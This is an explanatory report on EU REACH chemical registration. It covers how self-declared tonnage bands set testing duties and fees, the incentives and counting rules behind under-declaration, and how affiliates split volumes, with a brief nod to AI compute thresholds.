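# Under-declared tonnage bands in EU chemical registration, and the comparison with AI compute thresholds

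## How a declared tonnage sets what a company must test and pay

*Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (European Parliament and Council, 2006), usually called REACH (registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals), is the European Union's main law on industrial chemicals. It requires companies, rather than public authorities, to find out how their chemicals affect people and the environment. A company that makes or imports one tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) by submitting a dossier of safety data. The amount of data required depends mainly on the company's annual tonnage of the substance, which the company calculates itself and declares as one of four bands.

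A company that declares a lower band than its volume requires owes fewer safety studies and pays a smaller fee. This is called under-declaration, whether it is deliberate or an honest mistake. Some rules for artificial intelligence now work similarly. Duties begin when training a model uses a set amount of computation, and the developer is the one who knows how much was used.

### Who registers, and who states the tonnage

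Manufacturers and importers in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) are responsible for registering chemicals. A manufacturer outside the area can appoint an only representative, a person or firm based inside it, to take over its importers' registration duties. A firm that buys a chemical from a supplier inside the area and only uses it does not register. ECHA's *Guidance in a Nutshell* (2017) lists full or partial exemptions, including waste, radioactive substances, polymers and substances in medicines or food. Intermediates, which a plant consumes to make another substance, need far less data if the company keeps them under strictly controlled conditions. The registration fee for these intermediates is the same at any tonnage, so the band matters less for them.

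If a substance requires registration, nobody may make it in the EU or place it on the market there until it is registered. The European Parliament and Council set this rule in an article headed "No data, no market".

The registrant declares its own tonnage band and builds the dossier to match. ECHA then checks that the required elements are present, collects the fee and issues a registration number. ECHA says that industry is responsible for safe use, and that regulators only carry out spot checks and deal with especially problematic areas.

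The preamble to REACH gives two reasons for using tonnage: volumes "provide an indication of the potential for exposure", and companies should carry the burden of assessment only above a volume that lets them afford it. Tonnage is only a rough proxy for exposure. Five tonnes of a solvent in household sprays may well reach more people than 500 tonnes inside a closed plant. Tonnage is also counted per manufacturer or importer, so ten unrelated importers with 90 tonnes each can bring 900 tonnes into the EU, and none of them will have to provide the studies required from 100 tonnes.

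### The four bands

Article 12 of the regulation links each tonnage band to annexes that list the required information. A registrant in a higher band must also provide everything required in the lower bands. The fees given here are the standard fees for larger companies, in force since 5 November 2025.

| Tonnes per year | Annexes that apply | Typical studies the band adds | Fee, registering alone | Fee, joint submission |
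|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | VII | Skin irritation in vitro, gene mutation in bacteria, toxicity to aquatic invertebrates | EUR 2,078 (nothing with full Annex VII data) | EUR 1,558 (nothing with full Annex VII data) |
| 10 to 100 | VII and VIII | Short-term repeated-dose toxicity, screening for reproductive toxicity, short-term toxicity to fish | EUR 5,585 | EUR 4,190 |
| 100 to 1,000 | VII and VIII, with testing proposals for IX | 90-day repeated-dose toxicity, effects on the unborn in one species, long-term toxicity to fish | EUR 14,939 | EUR 11,204 |
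| 1,000 or more | VII and VIII, with testing proposals for IX and X | Effects on the unborn in a second species, an extended study of reproduction across a generation | EUR 40,270 | EUR 30,202 |

A registrant at 10 tonnes or more also writes a chemical safety report, which assesses the substance's hazards and, if it proves hazardous, the exposure from each use.

Unlike the other studies, those in Annexes IX and X are not commissioned before registration. A registrant that lacks one submits a testing proposal, which is a plan for the study, and ECHA examines it before any laboratory work starts. Many of these studies use vertebrate animals, and the law treats such tests as a last resort. The large bill for crossing 100 tonnes therefore comes some time after registration, which affects the incentive to under-declare.

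Registrants in the same tonnage band can face very different costs. A registrant may leave out a study listed in the annexes if it can justify doing so, for example by citing data on a similar substance or showing that nobody comes into contact with the chemical. In the lowest band, some substances that were on the market before REACH and raise no particular concern need only physicochemical data, such as flammability.

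The bands look settled for now. On 27 April 2026 Commissioner Roswall told members of the European Parliament that the European Commission would not propose its long-delayed revision of REACH, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). In August the Commission's *Researchers call for greater consideration of chemical mixtures* (2026) still described major changes as unlikely in the near future.

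### What registration costs

The fee is usually the smaller part of the cost. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2067* (2025) raised the standard fees by 19.5% to catch up with inflation but did not change the lower rates for small and medium-sized companies. A micro enterprise that registers alone at 100 to 1,000 tonnes pays EUR 625, while a large company pays EUR 14,939.

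Registrants have so far declared their own company size, and ECHA has verified it afterwards. The European Commission found that these checks took a lot of work, and from 5 February 2027 a company will have to prove its size before it claims a fee reduction. The regulation that introduces this requirement makes no similar change for the declared tonnage band.

ECHA's *Practical considerations before testing* gives indicative prices for single studies, taken from a 2012 catalogue by Cefic, the European chemical industry's trade association. The eight Annex VII studies it prices add up to about EUR 31,000, which excludes the physicochemical tests. Annex VIII adds roughly EUR 216,000 to 225,000, depending on the choice of mutagenicity tests. That range leaves out three animal tests that have applied only in certain cases since 2016. Two studies make up about two thirds of the Annex VIII total: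 the reproductive screening at EUR 97,120 and the short-term repeated-dose study at EUR 52,925. The totals apply to a company that needs every study and has to buy each one new. ECHA offers the prices only as orders of magnitude, and they will have risen since 2012.

Crossing the 10-tonne threshold therefore costs about seven times as much in studies as entering the system. Small firms have complained about this. In 2018, ECHA responded to a proposal for data requirements that rise in stages within the lower bands. It said it understood the concern about how testing costs affect small companies' growth, and suggested taking the matter to the Commission.

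ECHA's price list stops at Annex VIII. Cefic's *What is takes to prepare and maintain a REACH registration dossier* puts the cost of a whole dossier at EUR 50,000 to 2,000,000, including ECHA's fee and the cost of running a consortium. Cefic is a trade association and has reason to stress the burden, and its range is too wide to estimate the cost of moving from one band to the next.

Testing also takes time. ECHA estimates that the human health tests take six to seven months for a 1 to 10 tonne registration and 11 to 14 months for 10 to 100 tonnes. Cefic estimates that the longest studies take three to four years. A new study can also lead to a stricter hazard classification, which may cost a company more in lost customers than the test did.

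### How co-registrants share the bill

All registrants of the same substance must join one submission. A lead registrant files the shared studies, and each of the others files its own details, including its tonnage band. The European Parliament and Council required this to cut costs and reduce animal testing.

A company that joins a registration later buys a letter of access from the lead registrant. According to the advisory firm REACHReady (2023), the letter covers the data required for the newcomer's own tonnage band. Article 30, which the European Parliament and Council wrote for the data-sharing forums that ran until June 2018, requires companies to make every effort to agree on a fair, transparent and non-discriminatory split of the costs. If they cannot agree, they share the costs equally. A registrant has to share only the cost of information that it must submit itself.

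Under that last rule, the band a company declares affects how much its competitors pay. If ten companies share the cost of an Annex IX study and one of them declares 90 tonnes instead of 110, the other nine pay its share.

The cost of a letter of access varies widely. The Cyprus Ministry of Labour and Social Insurance's *Registration fees* gives "some thousands" of euros as the usual figure. This differs from Cefic's range because buying into data that many companies have already paid for is much cheaper than producing it. A newcomer may also use free of charge any study that a registrant submitted at least 12 years earlier, as ECHA notes. The original registration deadlines for the two highest bands fell in 2010 and 2013, so by late 2026 the studies in those first dossiers cost a newcomer nothing. Annex IX and X studies that were submitted later, after a testing proposal, are still within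 the 12-year period.

### Registering at 90 tonnes instead of 110

Suppose a company must choose between the bands on either side of 100 tonnes. At 90 tonnes it must submit the information required by Annexes VII and VIII and a chemical safety report. At 110 tonnes it must also submit testing proposals for Annex IX, and later the studies themselves. This example assumes that the missing Annex IX studies cost EUR 400,000 in total. That is in proportion to the Annex VIII prices, given that Annex IX contains longer versions of the same kinds of test, but the studies might cost a fraction of that for a substance with good existing data.

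A sole registrant saves EUR 9,354 in fees and EUR 400,000 in studies, or about EUR 409,000 in all.

For one of ten co-registrants, the fee difference is EUR 7,014. If all ten are above 100 tonnes and split the studies equally, the company's share is EUR 40,000. Under-declaring would then save it about EUR 47,000 and raise the share of each of the other nine to about EUR 44,400. The company's share is larger when fewer of the ten need Annex IX data. If only this company and one other are above 100 tonnes, its share is EUR 200,000. If it is the only one, it saves nearly as much as a sole registrant would.

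A low declaration can also prevent hazard data from being produced. When nine other companies fund the studies anyway, it shifts costs among competitors and the data are still produced, but when the company is the only one above the threshold, nobody does the study.

These savings also depend on the company staying out of the higher band permanently. If it declares more than 100 tonnes three years later, it has only delayed the expense. At an assumed interest rate of 5%, delaying a payment of EUR 400,000 for three years is worth about EUR 54,000.

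### When a low declaration pays

Whether a false low band pays comes down to a comparison. Let *S* be the saving, *p* the chance that someone discovers the shortfall during the life of the registration, and *C* everything that discovery then costs the company. On average, declaring low is cheaper when

*S* > *p* × *C*.

If the under-declaration is discovered, the company must pay for the skipped studies and the unpaid fee, which together equal *S*. It must also pay the penalty, which national law sets, and it may lose sales while it corrects the registration. Call these extra costs *F*, so that *C* = *S* + *F*. The company breaks even when the chance of discovery is *S* / (*S* + *F*). The table gives this break-even chance for two assumed values of *F*: EUR 100,000 for a case that ends in a moderate fine, and EUR 1,000,000 for one where sales stop for a while. It uses the study costs assumed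 above.

| Position of the company | Saving *S* | Break-even chance if *F* is EUR 100,000 | Break-even chance if *F* is EUR 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole registrant | EUR 409,354 | 80% | 29% |
| One of ten, two of which need Annex IX | EUR 207,014 | 67% | 17% |
| One of ten, all of which need Annex IX | EUR 47,014 | 32% | 4% |

With the smaller loss, a sole registrant would gain on average from under-declaring unless the chance of discovery exceeded 80%. With the larger loss, a company that splits the cost of its studies ten ways would gain on average only if it were nearly certain to escape discovery. The fee makes up only about 2% of the saving in the first row. It matters even less for a micro enterprise, which gets no statutory discount on studies but whose fee rises by only EUR 391 at the threshold.

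The formula leaves out the benefit of delay, which a company keeps even if it is caught several years later. This makes a low declaration somewhat more attractive than the table suggests. The formula also leaves out the fear of prosecution or of losing a customer, and managers with those fears will demand much better odds than the break-even figure. Most importantly, the calculation shows who would gain from under-declaring, but it is not evidence that any particular company, or any particular share of companies, has done so.

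### Reasons to register high

Some registrants have an incentive to declare a higher tonnage band than they currently need. A company whose volume reaches the next threshold must, under Article 12, immediately inform ECHA of the additional information it needs. It may then have to negotiate with co-registrants, buy a letter of access and update the dossier while orders are coming in. A company at 95 tonnes with a growing market may prefer to do this work in advance.

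A company pays almost the same in fees whether it registers in a higher tonnage band at the start or moves up later. For a sole registrant, moving from the 10 to 100 tonne band to the next one costs EUR 9,353, which is within a euro of the difference between the two registration fees. Under *Commission Regulation (EC) No 340/2008* (2008), moving down is free, and so is moving back up to a band the registrant has already paid for.

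The cost of declaring a higher tonnage band to leave room for growth also depends on the studies that band requires. If the Annex IX data are old enough to use for free, or the letter of access is cheap, the higher band costs little more than the fee. A sole registrant that would have to fund new animal studies has good reason to wait until it needs them.

### Six situations that look alike from outside

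An inspector or a competitor usually sees only a tonnage band, a customs figure or an update to a dossier. Judging the company's conduct requires separate evidence on three points. A calculation like the one above shows the incentive. Comparing the declared band with the volume that the law counts shows whether there is a mismatch. Establishing motive requires evidence of what people in the company knew and why they acted. The six cases below differ on these points, and all use the 100-tonne threshold.

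1. False declaration. The company knows that its countable volume is 110 tonnes and declares 10 to 100. The band is too low and the company intends it to be. Volume records can prove the first part. The second takes something more, such as an internal message or a forecast that the company kept out of the dossier.

2. Unnoticed growth. The company registered correctly at 90 tonnes, sales rose to 110, and nobody told the person in charge of the registration. Plain counting errors belong here as well. The band is just as wrong as in a false declaration and the company has saved just as much money, so neither the mismatch nor the saving can tell the two apart.

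3. Lawful splitting among affiliates. Two companies in one group import 55 tonnes each. The law counts per manufacturer or importer, and each is a legal entity of its own, so both are right to declare 10 to 100. The group total of 110 tonnes looks like a mismatch only to someone who adds up the wrong figures. The group may even have chosen the arrangement to avoid the studies. That would establish a motive without a breach, provided that each company really does import what it declares.

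4. A real cut in volume. The company turns away orders and stops at 90 tonnes because the next ten would bring the Annex IX studies with them. Its reason is the threshold and its band is correct. Less of the chemical reaches the market through this company, which is at least consistent with the purpose of a volume threshold.

5. A downgrade timed to a request for studies. ECHA sends the company a draft decision, the version of a request for studies on which a registrant may comment, and the company responds by moving its registration to a lower band. Volume may truly have fallen, or the company may be trying to escape the request. The timing raises the question and cannot settle it. ECHA's Board of Appeal has ruled on several such cases, and Cefic's *Guide for compliance with EU REACH Article 22(1) deadlines* (2021) has had to revise its advice on tonnage decreases twice since, in November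 2023 and June 2025. The later edition tells companies that each decrease needs an individual assessment.

6. Over-declaration. The company holds a registration for 100 to 1,000 tonnes and handles 60. It may have wanted room to grow, or lost a customer and never bothered to move down. The mismatch is real, but the company has taken on more duties than its volume requires, and a count of "wrong bands" that mixes this case with the others will overstate avoidance.

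## Counting the tonnes in a year, an average or a forecast

A company can handle 110 tonnes of a substance and still belong in the band below 100, because not every tonne counts. To find its band, it adds up the quantities that count over the period the law sets. Until the end of 2019, many companies used a three-year average, but since then all of them have had to use the calendar year.

### What counts towards the total

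A company adds the tonnes it manufactures in the EU, including any it exports, to the tonnes it imports. The European Parliament and Council defined import as physical introduction into the customs territory. A tonne therefore counts when the company makes it or when it arrives, regardless of when it is sold. In *Questions and answers* (2018), ECHA told companies that they could keep selling stock they had made or imported before the last registration deadline, even if they never registered the substance.

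The weight of a substance includes impurities and any additive that keeps the substance stable. It excludes any solvent that the company could remove without changing the substance, so 120 tonnes of a solution that is one quarter removable solvent count as 90 tonnes. If one legal entity makes the substance at several plants, it adds their output together.

For a mixture, the company multiplies the total weight by the substance's share, which it can usually find on the supplier's safety data sheet. If the sheet gives only a range, the company should use the highest value, according to version 4.0 of ECHA's *Guidance on registration* (2021). The company then adds up the results for all the mixtures it imports.

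A substance in finished objects, which REACH calls articles, counts only if the objects are meant to release it, as a scented toy is. In an example from ECHA, a company imports three types of article, each containing 60 tonnes of a substance. One type is not meant to release any of it, and the other two release 40 and 10 tonnes. The company counts 120 tonnes, the full amount in the two types that release the substance. It does not have to register the substance if another company has already registered it for that use.

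Polymers are exempt from registration, but the monomers in them are not. A company that makes or imports a polymer must register any monomer that makes up at least 2% of the polymer's weight and totals at least one tonne a year, unless someone further up the supply chain has already done so. An importer of plastic pellets may not realise that it must register one of their ingredients.

### What a company leaves out or counts separately

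Some uses are exempt from registration or have their own rules, and the company subtracts those tonnes before it looks up its band. ECHA's guidance includes four worked examples.

| Substance | Total tonnes | Tonnes that do not set the band | Tonnes that set the band | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium hydroxide, partly for medicines | 120 | 70 | 50 | 10 to 100 |
| Substance partly for product research | 11 | 2 | 9 | 1 to 10 |
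| Copper sulphate, partly an approved pesticide ingredient | 100 | 50 | 50 | 10 to 100 |
| Substance partly used as an intermediate | 2,300 | 1,700 | 600 | 100 to 1,000 |

In each example the total would put the company one band too high. Someone who compares a customs or production total with the declared band would wrongly suspect under-declaration in all four. A company also leaves out goods in transit under customs supervision if nobody processes them.

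These exclusions depend on facts that a tonnage record does not contain. The research exemption lasts five years, unless ECHA extends it, and the company must notify ECHA to use it. The 1,700 tonnes of intermediate stay out of the calculation only while the company and its customers keep the substance under strictly controlled conditions. If they do not, all 2,300 tonnes count and the company belongs in the top band. When the substance goes to another site for processing, the registrant may rely on the user's confirmation that it meets the conditions. A registrant can therefore record every tonne correctly and still declare too low a band if a customer fails to contain the substance.

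### The three-year average and its end

Article 3(30) of REACH defines "per year" as per calendar year, with an exception for phase-in substances. These were already on the market before REACH, and most are listed in an inventory of chemicals sold in the European Community in 1981. If a company had made or imported such a substance for at least three consecutive years, it used its average tonnage over the three preceding calendar years.

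The final registration deadline for phase-in substances passed in 2018, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/1692* ended the averaging method on 31 December 2019. The Commission wanted to treat companies equally whether or not their substances had been on the market before REACH, and it chose the end of a calendar year to give them time to change their calculations. Because it made the change in a separate regulation and did not amend Article 3(30), a compliance officer who reads only REACH can still conclude that the old method applies. In its current guidance, ECHA tells registrants to calculate their tonnage by calendar year, from 1 January to 31 December, at all times after registration.

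Three companies with different sales patterns illustrate the effect of the change at the 100-tonne threshold. Each has handled a phase-in substance for three years, and its average annual tonnage over those years determines its band for year 4.

| Tonnes in years 1, 2 and 3 | Average | Band in year 4 under averaging | Years at 100 tonnes or more by calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 170, 60 | 96.7 | 10 to 100 | Year 2 |
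| 20, 60, 180 | 86.7 | 10 to 100 | Year 3 |
| 150, 120, 40 | 103.3 | 100 to 1,000 | Years 1 and 2 |

The company with a single large year handles 170 tonnes in year 2 but stays in the lower band under averaging. Under the calendar-year rule, it reaches the higher band during that year. In year 3 it is back at 60 tonnes, and both methods put it in the lower band.

Averaging delayed the growing company's move into the higher band. If its volume stays at 180 tonnes in year 4, its average for year 5 is 140 tonnes, and it enters the higher band only then. Counted by calendar year, with an even flow of deliveries, it passes 100 tonnes in late July of year 3, about 17 months earlier. The shrinking company gains from the new rule. Averaging kept it in the higher band in year 4, after it had handled 40 tonnes in year 3. Now it can move down as soon as its yearly volume falls.

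Anyone judging an old declaration has to apply the rule in force at the time. A company that registered in early 2018, after volumes of 20, 60 and 180 tonnes in the previous three years, was entitled to declare 10 to 100 tonnes because its average was about 87. Using the same average in a 2021 dossier would be a mistake, though quite possibly an innocent one.

### Moving deliveries across the year end

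Because tonnage is counted by calendar year, an importer can stay in a lower band by delaying a shipment. Suppose it expects 108 tonnes this year and asks its supplier to hold back nine of them until January. It then imports 99 tonnes this year and belongs in the lower band. This is lawful if the shipment really arrives in January, because the definition of import does not depend on the reason for the timing. Recording a December arrival as a January one would be a false declaration.

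Holding back deliveries works for a single peak, but not for long if demand is steady. If the importer needs 108 tonnes every year, it must hold back 18 tonnes at the end of the second year and 27 at the end of the third, which is a quarter of its annual supply and enough for customers to notice. Someone checking a total just under a threshold can compare the December and January arrivals with those of earlier years, although a late ship and a deliberate delay look the same in those figures.

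Averaging over three years made it less useful to move tonnes across the year-end. Moving nine tonnes out of the three-year period lowered the average by only three, while moving nine tonnes out of the year under the present rule lowers the total by all nine. The switch to yearly totals stopped companies with growing volumes from postponing their duties, but it also gave companies more to gain by moving tonnes from late December into January.

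### Registering on a forecast

A company registers before it starts to make or import a substance, so the first tonnage it reports is an estimate. Annex VI of REACH, as reproduced in REACH Online's *Information on manufacture and use(s) of the substance(s)*, requires the estimated quantity for the calendar year of registration. If production starts late in the year, ECHA allows the company to use its forecast for the next full year so that it doesn't have to update the dossier almost immediately.

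A company may choose its band based on forecast tonnage, but it does not have to. If it starts in October and expects 30 tonnes by December and 120 the following year, it can declare 10 to 100 tonnes now and move up when it reaches 100, or declare the higher band from the start. Either choice is defensible on the day it registers.

A forecast that turns out too low does not make the original declaration false. To show that the company knew its forecast was too low, an investigator would need a document written before registration, such as a supply contract or a sales budget for a larger volume. Without one, the later tonnage shows only that the band has become too low.

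In a checklist for co-registrants, Cefic's *Guide for compliance with EU REACH Article 22(1)* (2025) compares the registered band with the previous calendar year's quantity, though it also calls for an update when the company is likely to exceed its band. ECHA has also asked for the preceding year's volume when companies move to a lower band during an evaluation, as it announced in *Tonnage band changes may now be taken into account during dossier evaluation* (2022). Last year's total is a sensible starting point for a check, but it cannot determine the current band. A company that imported 95 tonnes last year and has contracts for 130 this year will pass that check in January but be in the higher band by autumn.

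### What happens at the next threshold

When a company's registered volume reaches the next threshold, Article 12(2) requires it to tell ECHA immediately what additional information it needs. It does this through an inquiry, which also puts it in touch with companies that already hold the data. In Cefic's looser view, the company might go straight to the lead registrant if a joint submission already has the data and an agreement to share them.

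Under Article 22(1)(c), the company must also update its registration "without undue delay" whenever its volume moves it into a higher or lower band. "Undue delay" had no definition for years, until *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/1435* set maximum periods, which took effect in December 2020.

| Change | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Higher band, all data available | Update within 3 months of reaching the band |
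| Higher band, new Annex VII or VIII tests needed | Start negotiating with a laboratory within 3 months of reaching the band, and update within 3 months of receiving the last test report |
| Higher band, Annex IX or X tests needed | Submit testing proposals within 6 months of identifying the need, or 12 months if they belong to a testing plan for a group of substances |
| End of manufacture or import | Update within 3 months |
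| Lower band | No fixed deadline |

Companies must act as quickly as they can within these deadlines, and missing one automatically counts as undue delay. Some companies get longer. A co-registrant that must wait for the lead registrant to update first gets three months from the day ECHA confirms that the lead's dossier is complete. In ECHA's example, a company that moves above 10 tonnes and must write its own chemical safety report has 12 months for the whole update.

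The European Commission set no deadline for moving to a lower band because a fall in volume may be temporary and a late update does no harm to health or the environment. A company can therefore stay in too high a band for a long time without missing a deadline.

ECHA says a company may keep producing at the higher volume while it prepares the update, as long as it meets the deadlines. A company that crosses 10 tonnes and needs new Annex VIII studies has three months to approach a laboratory, and another three months to file once it has the last test report. If the tests take a year, it can spend about 18 months above 10 tonnes with a registration for 1 to 10 tonnes without breaking any rule, provided that it told ECHA at once. It looks the same from outside as a company that has done nothing, but its inquiry to ECHA and its letters to the laboratory show the difference.

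It is less clear when the six-month period for testing proposals starts. Under the regulation, it starts when the company identifies the need for a test, but according to a flowchart in ECHA's guidance, it starts when the company reaches the higher band. ECHA's version is stricter for a company that identifies the need late.

The regulation also has no rule for a volume that drops back before the deadline. If deliveries are even, the company that handled 60, 170 and 60 tonnes passes 100 tonnes in early August of year 2, and its six-month deadline falls in early February of year 3. By then it expects only 60 tonnes for the year. It clearly had to inform ECHA in August, but it could argue that it no longer owes the testing proposals.

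### Tracking volumes, and where errors come in

The European Commission wrote in the preamble to the 2020 regulation that registrants must monitor all relevant information, and that information counts as new once a company could reasonably have been expected to know it. A company that updates late because it did not notice its tonnage had grown therefore still breaches the duty to update.

Cefic recommends that companies automatically track each substance's total volume for each legal entity, for instance with the tracking function in SAP, a business software package. At a minimum, it says, they should check every registration's band once a year. A yearly check is too slow when a company has a duty to act immediately. A company that checks only in January may find that it passed 100 tonnes the previous July and that, if all the data were available, its three months ran out in October.

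A useful tracker keeps a running total that restarts on 1 January and warns the company well before a threshold. It also has to apply all the counting rules above. Suppose that a company does the following in one year:

- It imports 48 tonnes of the pure substance.
- It imports 150 tonnes of a cleaning mixture that contains 20 to 30% of the substance, which counts as 45 tonnes.
- It makes 12 tonnes at one plant and 10 at another.
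- It sells nine tonnes of its own production for use in medicines, which it subtracts.

The total is 106 tonnes, so the company belongs in the 100 to 1,000 tonne band. Any one of the following mistakes would put it in the 10 to 100 tonne band.

| Mistake | Calculated tonnes |
|---|---|
| Uses the middle of the concentration range, 25% | 98.5 |
| Forgets the second plant | 96 |
| Averages with the two previous years, which were 85 and 95 tonnes | 95.3 |
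| Forgets the mixture | 61 |

The mixture can also make the count too high. If the supplier confirms that the true share is 22%, the mixture contains 33 tonnes of the substance, the total falls to 94 tonnes, and the lower band is correct. ECHA recommends using the top of the range only for companies that have nothing more precise, so asking the supplier is a legitimate way to stay below a threshold. The company should keep the supplier's answer on file.

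An only representative has a harder job counting tonnes, because other companies receive the imports. The European Parliament and Council require it to keep up-to-date records of the quantities imported and the customers supplied. If an importer or the manufacturer abroad reports late, the representative's total is too low even when its arithmetic is correct.

The size of an error is weak evidence of its cause. Forgetting the mixture produces the largest gap in the table but is an easy mistake for a purchasing department to make, while using the middle of the range falls only 1.5 tonnes short of the threshold and could be deliberate. The company's records for other substances and earlier years are better evidence. If it has always used the middle of the range, even where no threshold was near, it has probably misunderstood the guidance. If it used the top of the range and switched methods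 when this substance approached 100 tonnes, it needs to explain why.

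## Counting by company when affiliates handle the same substance

A company applies these counting rules only to its own tonnes, because Article 12 of REACH counts "per manufacturer or importer". Three companies with the same owner therefore have three separate bands rather than one for their combined volume.

National company law determines what counts as one company. A branch office has no legal personality, so its tonnes belong to the head office. A subsidiary is a separate registrant even if its parent owns every share. ECHA warns that businesses use words such as "branch" and "office" loosely, and advises checking whether a given unit is a separate legal entity. A Dutch company that runs a German plant as a branch adds the plant's output to its own. If it turns the branch into a German subsidiary, the output counts separately, even if production at the plant doesn't change.

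When one affiliate buys from another inside the European Economic Area, the tonnes count only for the company that made or imported them. Anyone who adds up purchase records across a group will count those tonnes twice.

Groups with several registrants are common. Cefic (2025) reported that the 196 companies in its programme for improving dossiers covered 1,125 legal entities with registrations, or nearly six each on average. That figure does not show how many of the affiliates handle the same substance. *Guidance for new registrants under UK REACH*, from the British regulator HSE, shows that Britain kept the requirement to register per substance and per legal entity when it set up its own system after leaving the EU.

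### What a group saves by splitting

Suppose a group imports 270 tonnes of a substance a year. If one company imports it all, that company belongs in the 100 to 1,000 tonne band, which adds the information requirements of Annex IX. If three affiliates import 90 tonnes each for the same customers, all three belong in the 10 to 100 tonne band, where the requirements end at Annex VIII.

The table repeats the comparison at each threshold, using the standard fees for large companies. It assumes that nobody else has registered the substance, so a single company registers alone, while the three affiliates file jointly.

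| Group total (tonnes) | Annexes for one company | Annexes for each of three affiliates | Fee, one company | Fees, three affiliates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 | VII to X | VII to IX | EUR 40,270 | EUR 33,612 |
| 270 | VII to IX | VII and VIII | EUR 14,939 | EUR 12,570 |
| 27 | VII and VIII | VII | EUR 5,585 | EUR 4,674 |
| 2.7 | VII | None | EUR 2,078 | None |

At 270 tonnes, the group avoids the Annex IX studies, which the earlier example assumed would cost EUR 400,000. It also saves EUR 2,369 in fees, because the rate for joint submissions is lower. If other companies had already registered the substance, the single company would pay the joint rate too, and splitting would raise the group's fees by EUR 1,366. Either way, the difference in fees is small compared with the cost of the studies.

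At the one-tonne threshold, splitting removes the duty to register. The Chemical Industries Association, a British trade body, says this threshold also applies to each legal entity. A company with 2.7 tonnes has to register, but three affiliates with 0.9 tonnes each do not. The group saves less money here, roughly EUR 31,000 in Annex VII studies at Cefic's 2012 prices, plus the physicochemical tests and any fee. But ECHA receives no dossier, so it has no declared band to check. The affiliates must still label the substance if they know it is hazardous, but they do not have to test it for effects on health.

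Splitting a substance's tonnage among affiliates is practical only when the total is at most a few times the threshold. A group handling 270 tonnes needs three companies to keep each one below 100 tonnes, but 28 to keep each one below 10.

### How volumes come to be divided

A group may make one substance in several companies because it bought a competitor, shares a plant with a partner or wants to limit its liability. Such a structure usually covers many substances and existed before any of them came near a threshold. Avoidance is more plausible if the group founded a company with no plant or staff shortly before the group's volume reached 100 tonnes. A plant that one affiliate owns and another runs also warrants scrutiny. ECHA says that one of the two must register the substance, which lets the group choose the registrant but does not obviously let the two companies divide the plant's output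 between them.

An international group can include several importers, because it often has a sales company in each of several countries, and each imports for its own customers. ECHA uses this as an example and leaves it to the group to assign the roles. The importer is the company responsible for bringing the goods in. That depends on who orders, who pays and who deals with customs, and none of these is conclusive alone.

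In another of ECHA's examples, company A orders eight tonnes from company B, a distributor in another EU country. B decides to buy from a manufacturer outside the EU, which ships the goods straight to A. The customs papers name A as the recipient, but B is the importer because it chose the source.

The same reasoning can mean that imports split among affiliates all count toward one company's tonnage. If a group's purchasing company chooses a foreign supplier, orders 270 tonnes and pays for them, it has probably imported all 270 tonnes, even if three affiliates each receive 90 and appear on the customs papers. It would then have to provide the Annex IX information. An investigator should also ask questions if deliveries switch from one affiliate to the next as each approaches 100 tonnes, or if the affiliates resell everything to the same sister company.

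A toll manufacturer makes a substance in its own plant for another company, often because a step such as distillation needs special equipment. The toll manufacturer registers what it makes, although the customer usually sells it. If a company orders 90 tonnes from each of three toll manufacturers, it does not count as the manufacturer of any of the 270 tonnes, and each supplier belongs in the 10 to 100 tonne band. Toll manufacture can also push a volume into a higher band, because a plant that makes 60 tonnes for each of two customers must register 120 tonnes. Avoidance is a more likely explanation if the customer has idle capacity of its own and outsources just enough production to stay below 100 tonnes.

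An only representative counts tonnes separately for each non-EU manufacturer it represents and files a separate registration for each, with its own band. ECHA treats companies outside the EU as separate manufacturers even if they belong to one group. A foreign group with three subsidiaries that each send 90 tonnes to the EU can therefore have three registrations in the lower band. The group cannot divide one subsidiary's exports among several representatives, because a manufacturer may appoint only one for each substance.

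In ECHA's example of how tonnage is counted, three importers bring in 19 tonnes of a substance from three manufacturers. One importer registers three tonnes itself, and an only representative registers eight tonnes for each of the other two manufacturers. All three registrations are in the lowest band, although a single registration for 19 tonnes would be in the next band up.

Manufacturers usually appoint a representative to spare their customers the work of registering, but this can raise the tonnage band. Ten importers that each buy 27 tonnes from one manufacturer would each register at 10 to 100 tonnes. A representative covering all ten would register 270 tonnes and must provide the Annex IX information.

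Errors and abuse are most likely in how tonnage is divided between the representative and the importer. An importer with 130 tonnes, of which a representative covers 50, correctly declares 80. ECHA expects the importer to keep records showing which tonnes the representative covers. If the representative's list shows only 20 tonnes for that importer, the importer has 110 tonnes of its own and belongs in the higher band. The importer and the representative may each have believed that the other was covering the remaining 30 tonnes.

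### Whether artificial splitting breaks a rule

Neither REACH nor ECHA's guidance on who must register and how to count tonnes has a provision against dividing a volume among affiliates. EU law does count affiliates together when deciding whether a company is small enough for a reduced registration fee, using a 2003 definition that adds in the staff and turnover of linked companies. The legislators therefore had a model for counting affiliates together when they wrote REACH, but they did not use it for tonnage.

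Under the ordinary rules, a split that exists only on paper does not lower a company's tonnage band. If one company makes or imports all 270 tonnes, its declared band of 10 to 100 tonnes is wrong, however the group divides the invoices.

A group is harder to judge when its affiliates really do import 90 tonnes each but divide the imports that way only because of the threshold. The Court of Justice of the EU has long held that companies may not rely on EU law for abusive ends. In *Emsland-Stärke* (2000), a German company had claimed export subsidies for starch products that went to Switzerland and came straight back. The Court held that abuse requires both that the company met the formal requirements without achieving the purpose of the rules, and that it artificially created the conditions for meeting them in order to gain the advantage.

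Later tax cases narrowed the principle. In *Halifax* (2006), the Court accepted that there is no abuse if the activity may have an explanation other than the tax advantage. In *Cadbury Schweppes* (2006), it protected subsidiaries that a group had set up abroad for tax reasons, provided they had real premises, staff and business there.

No published ruling appears to apply this principle to tonnage under REACH. An authority that tried to apply it could argue that three affiliates cause as much exposure as one company and that the group can afford the studies just as well. The group could reply that the legislators chose to count by company, and that three unrelated importers would have produced the same result. An affiliate with its own warehouse, staff and customers would probably withstand such a challenge, even if an internal memo mentioned the threshold. A company with no employees, founded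 the month before the first shipment, would be much more vulnerable.

The Court has been stricter about splitting in environmental law. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), it held that countries must not set size thresholds that let developers avoid an environmental impact assessment by splitting up a project. But that assessment covers a project's effects, whoever builds it, whereas Article 12 counts tonnage by individual company.

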